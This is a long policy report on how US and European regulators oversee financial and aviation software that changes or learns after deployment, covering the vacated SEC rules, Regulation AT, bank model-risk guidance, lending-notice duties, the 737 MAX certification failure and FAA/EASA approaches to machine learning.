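Private funds, such as hedge funds and private equity funds, mostly take money from institutions and wealthy people. In August 2023 the SEC adopted rules for their advisers, partly under section 211(h). The rules would have required advisers to send investors quarterly statements on fees and performance, and would have restricted special terms for favoured investors. Six industry associations sued, and the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down the rules on June 5, 2024.

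In *NA of Private Fund Managers v. SEC*, the court held that section 211(h) applies to retail customers, although Judge Kurt Engelhardt (2024) conceded that "at first blush" it seems to cover any investment adviser. The SEC had argued that Congress deliberately switched from "retail customers" to "investors" in this provision. Engelhardt thought that unlikely in the middle of a section that mentions retail customers at least 30 times. He also noted that Congress had dealt with private fund advisers in a separate part of the Dodd-Frank Act, more than 250 pages earlier, and reasoned that the "other matters" in section 211(h) had to resemble what came before them.

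The court did not rule on the predictive analytics proposal, but Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC Private Fund Adviser Rules in Full* (2024) points out that the part covering investment advisers rested on the same authority. The proposal covered investors in private funds, and the SEC could hardly have defended that coverage in the Fifth Circuit after the ruling. Opponents could probably have sued there, because the Advisers Act lets a challenger sue where it resides or has its principal office, and one association based in Texas was enough in the private fund case.

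The ruling did much less damage to the proposal's core, which concerned ordinary customers. For brokers, the proposal already defined an investor as a person seeking services for personal, family or household purposes. The SEC could have dropped private funds and institutional clients and kept the rest. It would still have had to explain how rules on advertisements and app design related to advice for retail customers, because the court had read "other matters" so narrowly.

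The SEC could not easily have switched to its antifraud power either. Section 206(4) of the Advisers Act lets it define fraudulent practices and prescribe means "reasonably designed to prevent" them. Engelhardt held that the agency must first define the fraud and then show that the rule is rationally connected to it. A model that drifts towards profitable recommendations may harm customers without anyone deceiving them.

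### Withdrawal without an explanation

On June 12, 2025, the SEC withdrew the proposal and 13 others. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that the agency does not intend to issue final rules and would begin any future rulemaking with a new proposal. It gives no reason for the withdrawal.

Politics explains the withdrawal at least as well as the legal objections do, though the objections may have contributed. Carlton Fields' *One Fell Swoop* treats the withdrawal as part of the Trump administration's wider regulatory overhaul and the approach of the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins. According to Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals*, most observers already doubted that the new commission would adopt the proposals. On the same day, the SEC also dropped plans on subjects as different as cybersecurity and outsourcing,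 which looks more like a general change of policy than a judgment about section 211(h).

The withdrawal is therefore much weaker evidence of a gap in the statute than the FDA's closing report on precertification, where the agency said its current authorities were an obstacle. Losing the outsourcing proposal matters for supplier changes, because the proposal would sometimes have required advisers to obtain reasonable assurances from outside providers that they could meet certain standards.

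### The CFTC and trading firms' source code

The CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) in December 2015. The revised version, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), describes the proposal as a set of risk controls, transparency measures and other safeguards for automated trading on futures exchanges. Trading firms would have had to limit the damage a faulty program could do, and some would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time.

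The proposal also dealt directly with changes to algorithms. According to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*, firms would have had to keep repositories of their source code. The original version would also have required them to test code changes before using them and to record who made each material change, when and why. An investigator could then have matched a market disruption to a particular edit.

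The most controversial question was who could see the code. A trading firm's source code can reveal its strategies, so a leak could be very costly. In 2015 the CFTC proposed letting its staff obtain the code on request. According to the law firm Cadwalader (2016), the revised version required a subpoena or a "special call" (a CFTC demand for information), and the commissioners would have had to vote to approve either one. JD Supra reported that the chairman and Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo still appeared to agree that the agency could add safeguards, such as limits on where and how long staff could examine the code.

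The agency abandoned the plan in June 2020. The CFTC (2020) objected in particular to registering firms that held no customer funds and to compelling source code without a subpoena, which the special call would still have allowed. It also cited objections that the risk controls could overlap and that the costs were out of proportion to the benefits. These objections concern the agency's policy and procedures, and do not establish that Congress had denied it the power to regulate trading algorithms.

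Even with the source code, the CFTC might not have understood much about a learning system. Suppose a trading program adjusts its internal settings after each trading day using that day's prices. After a year, it would have changed about 250 times without anyone editing its code. A record of code changes would be empty unless it also covered the learned settings, and even with those, the CFTC might not be able to tell why the program made a particular trade.

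### Principles for exchanges

The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT by a 3–2 vote and voted 4–1 the same day to propose a replacement, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). It adopted the replacement that December. Its three principles apply to exchanges instead of trading firms. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions caused by electronic trading. It must also put electronic orders through risk controls before they can trade, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

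Mondaq's *CFTC Proposes New Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* lists problems the agency had in mind, including "fat finger" orders, in which someone mistypes a price or quantity, and malfunctioning systems that send too many messages.

The principles work well for changing software because they don't depend on knowing what changed. If an exchange rejects any order above 500 contracts, it will stop an order for 5,000 whether a trader mistyped it or a retrained program produced it. But such controls catch only behaviour that looks abnormal to the exchange. A program that learned to mislead other traders with small orders within the limits could pass every check.

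### What the agencies can still do

Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, so they must act in the client's best interest and eliminate or at least disclose conflicts. Brokers must follow Regulation Best Interest when they make recommendations to retail customers. Peirce argued that these continuing duties already let the SEC pursue firms that misuse technology. The duties apply even when a supplier changes the model. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, states that a broker that outsources a function must still supervise it.

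The clearest remaining gap is in the regulation of brokers' apps that influence customers without recommending anything. For example, a prompt that encourages frequent trading may fall outside Regulation Best Interest. Uyeda acknowledged that there might be a gap and thought the SEC should have proposed a narrower rule to address it.

The SEC can learn about firms' models through routine examinations. In 2021 its staff reported that nearly all the automated advisers they had examined received deficiency letters, often because their compliance programmes, including testing, were weak. The agency's examination priorities for fiscal year 2026 include whether firms adequately supervise their use of AI and describe its abilities accurately. In February 2025 it set up an enforcement unit whose remit includes fraud involving AI. In a December 2024 advisory, CFTC staff reminded firms that existing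 derivatives law applies when they use AI. The ban on market manipulation, for instance, covers trades made by a program.

The SEC relied on existing duties, rather than a rule about AI, in its case against Two Sigma, an investment firm that relies heavily on computer models. It charged the firm with breaching its fiduciary duty and failing to supervise an employee, and in January 2025 the firm agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. The SEC found that employees had identified weaknesses in some of the firm's models by March 2019, but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. In the meantime, the unsupervised employee made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models, and the firm made investments it would not otherwise have made. It repaid affected clients $165 million.

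By then the harm had occurred, and the SEC acted almost six years after staff first noticed the weaknesses. A duty to log every material change to a model might have helped examiners find the problem earlier. The SEC could probably impose that duty on advisers without section 211(h), because section 204 of the Advisers Act separately lets it require records and expressly covers private funds. The Fifth Circuit struck down a recordkeeping amendment along with the private fund rules, but only because the records served rules it had already found unlawful.

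## How do financial supervisors oversee models they never approve?

The SEC penalized Two Sigma almost six years after the firm's own staff noticed weaknesses in its models. Bank supervisors have a better chance of catching such problems early because they visit even when nothing has gone wrong. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) oversee most state-chartered ones alongside state authorities. A bank can replace a lending model overnight without their permission, but examiners can read its files, question its staff and ask to see how a model performs. Some examiners work at the largest banks year-round.

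The main power behind these visits comes from section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. A regulator can order a bank to stop if, "in the opinion of" the regulator, the bank is engaging or has engaged in an "unsafe or unsound practice". The regulator can also act if it has reasonable cause to believe that the bank is about to engage in one. Some unsafe practices can lead to fines or the loss of deposit insurance.

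The statute does not define "unsafe or unsound practice." When Congress created the power to issue these orders in 1966, the regulator John Horne described such a practice as conduct "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" that might bring abnormal risk or loss. Some courts have followed his description. In 1978 a federal appeals court wrote that Congress had left the "progressive definition and eradication" of unsafe practices to the regulators.

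Horne's description can cover a failure to test a retrained model, just as it can a failure to check a borrower's collateral. Most of the financial regulators interviewed for the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) thought their existing powers were generally sufficient to supervise AI for now. The exception was the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions.

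### From the 2011 guidance to the 2026 guidance

The OCC and the Federal Reserve explained how a bank should manage its models in guidance of April 2011, known as SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. Four of its recommendations bear directly on changing software:

- **Inventory:** keep a list of models in use, in development or recently retired.
- **Validation:** have people independent of the developers check a model before use and after material changes.
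- **Ongoing monitoring:** compare the model's output with actual results, and review at least once a year whether it still works as intended.
- **Change control:** let only approved people alter the code, and log every change.

This gave the bank's own staff much of the work that an FDA reviewer does for a medical device.

The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps validation and monitoring but leaves more to the bank. It describes a model inventory as common industry practice, and it treats changes to a model mainly as one factor in deciding how often to validate it. A bank that urgently needs a model may use it before validation is complete, with extra controls. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

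This flexibility is defensible, since a full annual validation of a simple, stable model may find very little. But the agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance, in a footnote that calls them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must work out suitable controls for these systems themselves. The OCC promised a request for information on AI "in the near future" in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change. The request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

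The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The framework covers AI in general, which a recent executive order renamed "super intelligence". The OCC (2026) considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance covers other models. Under the framework, a bank may classify a system's risk by its potential consequences, how much it may do by itself and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

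The framework addresses change more directly than the April guidance does. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that a bank may reassess a system's risks after a material change and adapt its validation to models that a supplier updates continuously. These steps are optional, since the framework sets no enforceable standards. The OCC also does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

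### One credit model, three changes

Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets uses a machine-learning model to decide who gets personal loans. The model estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting within a year, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 6%.

The bank retrains the model every quarter. Under SR 11-7, it would have decided whether each retraining was a material change, validated the new version if so, and logged the change. Under the 2026 guidance, it can set its own schedule based on the model's importance and how often it changes. In either case, the bank can release the new version without filing anything, and an examiner can later ask for the test results.

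*Drift* is harder to spot. Many banks watch for it with the population stability index, which compares the scores of current applicants with those of the applicants used to develop the model. For each band of scores, the bank calculates

(current share − original share) × ln(current share ÷ original share)

and adds up the results. Suppose 50% of the original applicants were low risk, 30% medium and 20% high, and the shares are now 35%, 35% and 30%. The index is about 0.10. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is stable and anything above 0.25 is a major shift, so this bank should probably look more closely.

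The index shows whether different people are applying, but not whether the model's predictions are still right. To check the predictions, the bank has to wait and see how many borrowers default. If it made 20,000 loans with an average predicted default rate of 3%, it should expect about 600 defaults. If it gets 900, the excess is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the bank learns this a year late, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The test is therefore much better at detecting loans the bank should not have made than applicants it should not have refused.

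Now suppose one input is a risk score from an outside company that revises its formula without notice. Under the 2026 guidance, the usual principles still apply, even if the supplier withholds its code and data. The bank should understand the product's design and performance and keep checking its accuracy. It could rerun a fixed set of old applications each night, as a device maker could with old scans, and investigate if the decisions change.

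### How examiners act without a rule

The agencies cannot punish a bank merely for ignoring this guidance. In 2021 they each adopted a rule stating that supervisory guidance lacks the force of law and that examiners will not criticize a bank for failing to comply with it. Examiners may still cite guidance as an example of sound practice. The 2026 guidance repeats that noncompliance will not draw criticism, but a footnote adds that the agencies can still act on "violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices" arising from poor model management.

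An examiner who finds a badly monitored model can make an observation, which the bank may decline to follow. The examiner can also issue a *matter requiring attention* (MRA), a stronger, formal finding that the bank is expected to correct. For the most serious problems, the agency can seek a section 8 order.

A binding rule would make enforcement much easier. If a regulation required banks to validate every retrained lending model before use, the agency would only have to show that a bank had skipped the validation. Without such a rule, the agency has to show that the bank's conduct was unsafe or unsound, which has been harder since November 2, 2026.

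In a joint rule, the OCC (2026) and the FDIC defined "unsafe or unsound practice" by regulation for the first time. A practice now qualifies only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and either has materially harmed the bank's finances or, if continued, is *likely* to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. For matters requiring attention (MRAs), the agencies had proposed a lower threshold, met if material harm "could reasonably be expected" or the bank has broken a banking-related law. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

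Both parts of the definition are hard to apply to AI. After 15 years of SR 11-7, an examiner could plausibly argue that prudent banks validate major changes to their credit models. A generally accepted standard is much harder to identify for an AI agent that banks began using last year. Some commenters asked the agencies to clarify what prudence requires for novel activities, but the agencies declined to publish a list of standards and left the question to examiners' judgment.

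The second part depends on the size of the bank. In the example, the model's drift caused 300 extra defaults at a loss of $8,000 each, or $2.4 million in total. For a bank with $5 billion in capital, that is about 0.05% of capital, which an examiner would struggle to call material. For a bank with $40 million in capital, the same loss would be 6%, which might well be material, but the April guidance is mainly aimed at banks with over $30 billion in assets.

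Neither calculation includes creditworthy people whom the model wrongly refused. Their loss does not count under the definition unless it also harms the bank.

Opponents of the rule argued that acting only when harm is likely will often be too late, and that weak policies and procedures can warn of financial trouble. The agencies replied that the claim about warnings did not match their experience. They also cited the March 2023 failures of large banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, as a reason to concentrate on material financial risks. Those failures support paying attention to such risks, but they don't show that examiners should wait until harm is likely. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap the new limits because they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

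The restriction comes from the agencies rather than Congress, so the gap is in the rules and not in the statute. The agencies describe their definition as partly "a matter of policy", and it is narrower than Horne's, which referred to "possible consequences". They also state that it does not limit their power to write rules. Section 39 of the same Act directs them to set operational and managerial standards for banks, so they could probably make model validation compulsory without new legislation.

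### What examinations have found

Examiners have occasionally used their powers on AI. The OCC has issued 17 MRAs related to AI since fiscal year 2020, according to the GAO report. In a review of seven large banks from 2019 to 2023, the OCC found that many managed their AI models satisfactorily, but some classified AI models as low risk, which can mean less frequent checks. The banks also gave limited information about their efforts to detect bias. The OCC made recommendations but issued no MRAs in that review.

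It is hard to judge from these figures how well supervision works. Examination findings are mostly confidential, and the count does not show how many of the 17 concerned a model that had changed. All 17 also predate the new definition.

Scrutiny has since increased. Regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported further efforts to contain AI risks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published new questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

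### Following the model to its supplier

Bank regulators can go further up the supply chain than the FDA can. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets them regulate and examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank, to the same extent as if the bank performed them itself. If the supplier of the risk score changed its formula, examiners could ask the supplier what it had changed and how it had tested the new version. Before the FDA could do the same, it would have to show that the supplier's product was a medical device.

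The Act does not require a supplier to get approval for an update. A bank may change its own model without permission, so a supplier doing the same work may too. The Act also fits some suppliers better than others. The services it lists include "statistical" functions, a term that describes credit scoring well. It is less clear that examiners could use the Act to inspect the developer of a general-purpose model that a bank's staff use to draft letters.

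The NCUA can examine how a credit union manages its suppliers, but unlike the bank regulators, it can't examine the suppliers' services. This matters because credit unions typically lack the resources to build AI themselves, so they use outside models for loan decisions, stress tests and customer support, among other tasks.

This is one of the clearest statutory gaps in the four sectors. Congress gave the NCUA temporary power over suppliers to prepare for the year-2000 computer bug and let that power lapse at the end of 2001. A court would therefore be very unlikely to find the same power implied in the agency's general authority. GAO recommended in 2015 that Congress consider granting it, and repeated the recommendation in 2025 because Congress had not acted.

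The NCUA has been inconsistent about authority over third-party vendors. An NCUA official asked Congress for it in May 2022, according to CU Times' *NCUA Details Its AI Programs, Asks Congress for Third-Party Vendor Authority* (2022). But in his reply to GAO's 2025 report, the NCUA's chairman warned that this authority might reduce the quality and quantity of services available to credit unions and create financial and operational risks for them. Vendors might indeed avoid small customers if serving them meant federal examination, though many of the same companies presumably serve banks and already face examination as a result.

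GAO also found that the NCUA's guidance on managing models, which dates from October 2016, covers only models of interest rate risk. The NCUA can close this gap by itself. It generally agreed with GAO's recommendation to broaden the guidance, and by March 2026 it had launched a web page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. GAO kept the recommendation open because the page contains no detailed guidance on models. The page mostly directs credit unions to material from other bodies.

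### Explaining a refusal

Lending law protects applicants whom bank supervisors can overlook. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant specific reasons or notice of the right to request them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally requires notice within 30 days of a completed application. A lender cannot satisfy the regulation by telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

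Suppose the bank approves a woman's application in March, retrains the model, and refuses an identical application in June. Her finances have not changed, but the new version gives more weight to how recently she opened her credit cards. The June notice has to state the reasons for the June decision, so the bank has to know which version scored her application and which factors most affected the result. If the outside risk score caused the refusal, the bank still has to give her an explanation.

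The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these duties to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons, even if the algorithm makes those reasons hard to identify. In the second circular, issued in September 2023, the bureau warned lenders not to pick the closest reason from its sample form if that reason did not reflect the actual decision.

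The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* names the second. Lenders lost an official explanation of how the law applies to AI, but the withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B. Consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in litigation, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025).

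Applicants can sue under the Act themselves, so enforcement does not depend entirely on a regulator's priorities. A refused applicant would not have to prove that the model threatened the bank's finances. Neither would an examiner who found inaccurate notices, if the agencies kept their proposed standard for MRAs, because a violation of a banking-related law is enough under that standard.

The notice requirement is still a limited check on a changing model. A lender may struggle to explain a complex model's decisions accurately, and an applicant can do little to verify the stated reasons. The reasons can also be accurate when the model's predictions are not. The June notice might correctly list the woman's new credit cards as a reason even if, because of drift, new cards no longer predict default.

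## Can aviation certification cover AI that keeps learning in service?

An aircraft manufacturer needs some form of approval before changing its flight-control software, unlike a bank replacing a lending model. An airliner may not lawfully fly with an unapproved version of that software. Aviation controls change the most tightly of the four sectors, so its rules are the worst fit for a system that changes itself.

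### From design approval to grounding

Section 44701 of title 49 of the U.S. Code gives the FAA a broad duty to set minimum standards for the design, construction and performance of aircraft, engines, propellers and onboard equipment, and for other practices it "finds necessary for safety in air commerce". Under section 44704, the agency must issue a type certificate for a design that meets those standards. It also issues an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft that conforms to its type certificate and is in condition for safe operation.

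The FAA's regulations cover design changes. *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026) explains that Part 21 governs certification and Part 25 sets the standards for large airliners. Under Part 21, a design change is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. A manufacturer can get a minor change approved by any method the FAA accepts, often without submitting data first, but it must support a major change with evidence that the altered aircraft meets the standards.

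The *changed product rule* determines which edition of the standards applies. The default is the current edition, but the manufacturer may use older ones for changes that are not significant, for parts of the aircraft that the change does not affect, or for current standards that would be impractical to meet or would add little safety.

If a product's design has a novel feature that the standards do not address, the FAA writes *special conditions* that must provide an equivalent level of safety. In October 2026, it proposed special conditions for an automated takeoff system on an Embraer regional jet, covering runway distances when the moment of lift-off varies (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*).

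When the agency finds an unsafe condition in a product that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design, it can issue an *airworthiness directive*, a binding rule that requires operators to inspect, modify or stop flying an aircraft.

Suppose a manufacturer sells a camera system in which a neural network warns pilots of obstacles on the runway. The manufacturer retrains the network on images of snowy airports, and the system's warnings change. This very likely counts as an appreciable effect on operational characteristics, which would make the update a major change. If the new version were unsafe, every aircraft that received the update would have it, and one directive could require its removal from all of them.

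### How the 737 MAX got through

These controls failed badly on the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software was fixed code with no AI. The FAA approved the aircraft in 2017 as a change to a design it had first certified in 1967. Under the changed product rule, Boeing kept some older features, including a crew alerting system that did not meet the current standard.

The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, altered its handling at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in those conditions. The early design worked only at high speed and could move the tail's stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees. During development Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and a single faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly.

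The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this expansion. The FAA's test pilots knew about the expansion, but key certification engineers did not. Boeing had presented MCAS as an addition to an existing system, and an internal memo had warned that calling it a new function might lead to more certification and training work. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

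A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people. Between the two crashes, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond to the fault. In December 2018, the agency estimated that the fleet might otherwise suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying until three days after the second crash.

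The FAA had enough statutory power at every stage. It could have demanded the revised safety assessment, written special conditions, or grounded the fleet in November 2018. But it lacked an accurate account of what had changed, partly because it had delegated much of the review to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. An international panel of regulators also criticized the rules themselves. It recommended judging every change by its effect on the whole aircraft, because reviewers had looked at MCAS in pieces.

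AI could make this failure easier to repeat. A Boeing engineer at least knew that the limit had gone from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Retraining a neural network changes thousands of numbers at once, and the people who did it may not know that the system has become more aggressive in some rare condition.

### What Congress altered in 2020

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA few new powers. The act mostly required the agency to use the powers it already had and required manufacturers to give it more information.

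A manufacturer of a large airliner must now disclose the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that changes the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. It must also report later information or design changes that would materially alter what it submitted. During certification, the FAA must check at several milestones whether a system has changed so much that it should count as novel. The agency may not delegate findings on the most critical features until it has validated the underlying assumptions about how pilots will react. Congress also told the FAA to improve its process for changed designs by assessing each change in the context of the whole aircraft, and to require manufacturers to run safety management systems. The FAA adopted a rule on those systems in 2024.

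The disclosure duty suits a retrained model fairly well. If a neural network could steer the aircraft, a new version that behaved differently would probably count as a design change to report. But the manufacturer could hardly describe each change in advance, or even afterwards, if the network retrained itself after every flight. The duty also covers only large airliners, while many of the first autonomous functions are likely to appear on drones and air taxis.

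### Why nobody can trace a neural network to its requirements

The main industry standard for airborne software, DO-178C, relies on documented links between requirements and code. A requirement for the aircraft ("warn the crew if the runway is blocked") leads to more detailed ones ("alert if an object within 30 metres of the centreline is taller than half a metre"), and these lead to lines of code. A reviewer can follow the links in either direction. The developer must remove or explain any line of code that serves no requirement.

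A neural network doesn't have that chain. A weight of 0.3172 in its fourth layer does not correspond to the half-metre rule or to anything else a person wrote down.

The standard's check on testing also fails for neural networks. For ordinary code, engineers measure how much of the program their tests have run, which shows them if, for example, no test reached the branch for a blocked runway at night. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. A network tested on only one photograph of an empty runway in sunshine would therefore get a perfect score.

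Testing on a huge scale could in theory replace the chain of explanation. If a system runs for *T* hours without failing, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*T*. FAA guidance sets targets for failure rates according to the harm a failure could cause, and the industry assigns software a matching design assurance level. (Engineers do not normally calculate a failure rate for software itself, so the last column is only an illustration.)

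| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Target: at most one failure in | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 billion flight hours | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous | 10 million flight hours | 30 million |
| C | Major | 100,000 flight hours | 300,000 |

A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would complete the test for Level C in one year, Level B in a century, and Level A in 10,000 years. Retraining the network would restart the count. Simulation is faster, but someone then has to show that the simulated runways resemble real ones.

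These are all problems of method. The FAA's 2024 roadmap offers a way to narrow them by separating the trained model, which is a mathematical function, from the code that runs it. Engineers can trace and test the code in the usual way, so only the function needs a new kind of evidence.

For that evidence, the FAA is studying three "overarching properties": intent (the system's definition matches what people want), correctness (the system meets that definition), and innocuity (the system does nothing else that is unacceptably harmful). The agency considers innocuity the hardest to assure.

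Another option is a simple, conventional monitor that overrides the network when its output leaves a safe range. The FAA asks why, if the backup can guarantee safety, it shouldn't be the main system. One reason is that the backup may be safe but crude. For example, it might abandon every landing at the first doubt. A monitor also works much better for some tasks than for others. It can easily reject a command to pitch the nose down 20 degrees, but if the runway camera misses a truck and the output is "clear", that output looks normal.

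### Approving a network that stays the same

The FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate for learned AI, its term for locked systems. Those rules require that a system perform its intended function and that its failures have acceptably small effects, but they do not prescribe how to build it. In one precedent, Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, replaced a slow algorithm for recommending cruising altitudes with a small neural network. The FAA and Collins agreed on how the company could show compliance through an *issue paper*, the document in which the agency and an applicant settle a certification question.

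Collins deliberately chose an easy case. The function was Level D, where a failure has only minor effects, and the pilot could ignore the advice. A Collins engineer quoted in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) said that the aim was to test the certification path and that the work with the FAA took more than a year. The older algorithm presumably also supplied correct answers to compare with the network's, which nobody has for photographs of runways. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, call the project proof that novel machine learning can be certified under existing processes. The project is good evidence that this is possible for low-risk advice, but it provides very little evidence that a network that lands an aircraft could be certified the same way.

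Each new version of a learned system needs a safety assurance process. FAA's *New ATM Requirement* (2024), a set of slides on air traffic software, proposes treating a retrained model as previously certified software. The applicant would assess what had changed and reuse its earlier documents where they were still valid. A similar approach on board aircraft could save a lot of work, but evidence that the old network recognized trucks doesn't show that the new one does.

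Evans reports that Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, told a panel he sees "a sweet spot between static and self-learning systems", in which companies periodically update a model without full recertification. This would resemble the FDA's change control plans. The FDA needed Congress to make the exception for high-risk devices, but the FAA could probably introduce this approach on its own, because the distinction between minor and major aircraft changes is in its own regulations. Aviation still lacks the rules for such updates and a method for showing that an update is safe.

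The agency handles *drift* through the manufacturer's programme for monitoring safety in service, as it does for conventional equipment. Something like drift has already affected the infrared cameras that help pilots see approach lights in fog, which worked less well when airports replaced hot incandescent lamps with cool LEDs. The runway camera could have similar trouble with a new kind of airport vehicle.

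### Approving a network that changes in flight

The FAA has no route to approval for learning AI, which adapts in service. In 2024 it wrote that such systems were a lower priority and would probably stay at the "discovery" stage of research for more than three years. It expected methods for safety-critical learned AI, which is trained beforehand and does not change in service, in three to five years. The FAA is concerned that a learning system could learn something false, or something true only of the places where it has flown.

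Suppose two aircraft leave the factory with identical runway cameras that learn from pilots' corrections. One flies from Anchorage and the other from Phoenix. After a winter of false alarms, the Anchorage camera has learned to ignore white shapes beside the runway, so it could also ignore a snowplough there.

This creates three regulatory problems. An airworthiness certificate requires an aircraft to conform to its approved design, and the Anchorage aircraft no longer has the network that the FAA examined. Each adjustment to the network may also be an unapproved design change. Finally, an airworthiness directive depends on aircraft of one type sharing a fault, but here the fault might exist in only one aircraft. The FAA could order every operator to switch off learning and restore the factory version, but it would first have to discover the problem in the Anchorage aircraft.

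A manufacturer could answer the first two points by defining the approved design as the learning process and fixed limits on what that process may change. Drug makers do something similar when they list a permitted pressure range for a tablet press. The FAA would then need to know that every network the process could produce within those limits was safe, so the problem of method would remain.

The FAA very likely has the power to write the new regulations that its roadmap says learning systems may need, such as rules on active monitoring or recurrent certification. Section 44701 covers whatever practices the agency finds necessary for safety, and courts still respect this kind of express discretion after *Loper Bright*. Section 44709 lets the agency reinspect an aircraft or its equipment at any time and amend or revoke a certificate if safety requires, so recurrent certification would largely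 mean using an existing power on a schedule. The objection that section 44704 assumes a finished design, and so excludes an open-ended learning process, seems weak because the same section lets the agency attach safety terms to a certificate. Few companies would raise that objection in court, since winning could block approval of their own products.

So the main obstacle for learning AI is a lack of methods, with gaps in the rules second. A statutory gap would be more likely if the FAA tried to regulate a company whose general-purpose model somebody else had built into an aircraft system. The agency avoids much of that problem by holding the system's designer responsible. It insists on treating AI as "an algorithm or computer" and rules out calling it a copilot, because describing AI as a colleague blurs who is accountable. The FDA's idea of examining generative AI much as one examines a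 doctor is nearly the opposite approach.

### Europe writes the general rules first

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general standards, while the FAA began with individual projects. On November 10, 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposed set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA describes it as a response to the EU's AI Act, which identifies the aviation domains concerned in Article 108. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

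The first proposal covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. Its exclusions include systems that learn in operation and systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to *Christmas Challenge*, 120magl's blog post on the draft. That matches EASA's earlier guidance, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as accepting only models trained offline on labelled examples, at Level C or below. In the meantime, EASA approves early projects through special conditions.

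In June 2026 EASA also proposed a third edition of its AI concept paper, open for comment until August 12 (EASA, 2026). The new edition adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. A model can be trained by reinforcement learning before release and then stay fixed, so the addition does not mean EASA accepts learning in flight. In a conference paper that September, EASA (2026) warned that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and suggested that regulators ask applicants how they will detect drift and declining performance after deployment.

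EASA's approach gives manufacturers a clearer idea of what to prepare, although an agency that writes general rules before approving many systems may require the wrong evidence. The FAA's approach produces tested examples, but only the companies involved see most of the detail. A manufacturer that wants to sell on both continents may have to do the certification work twice.

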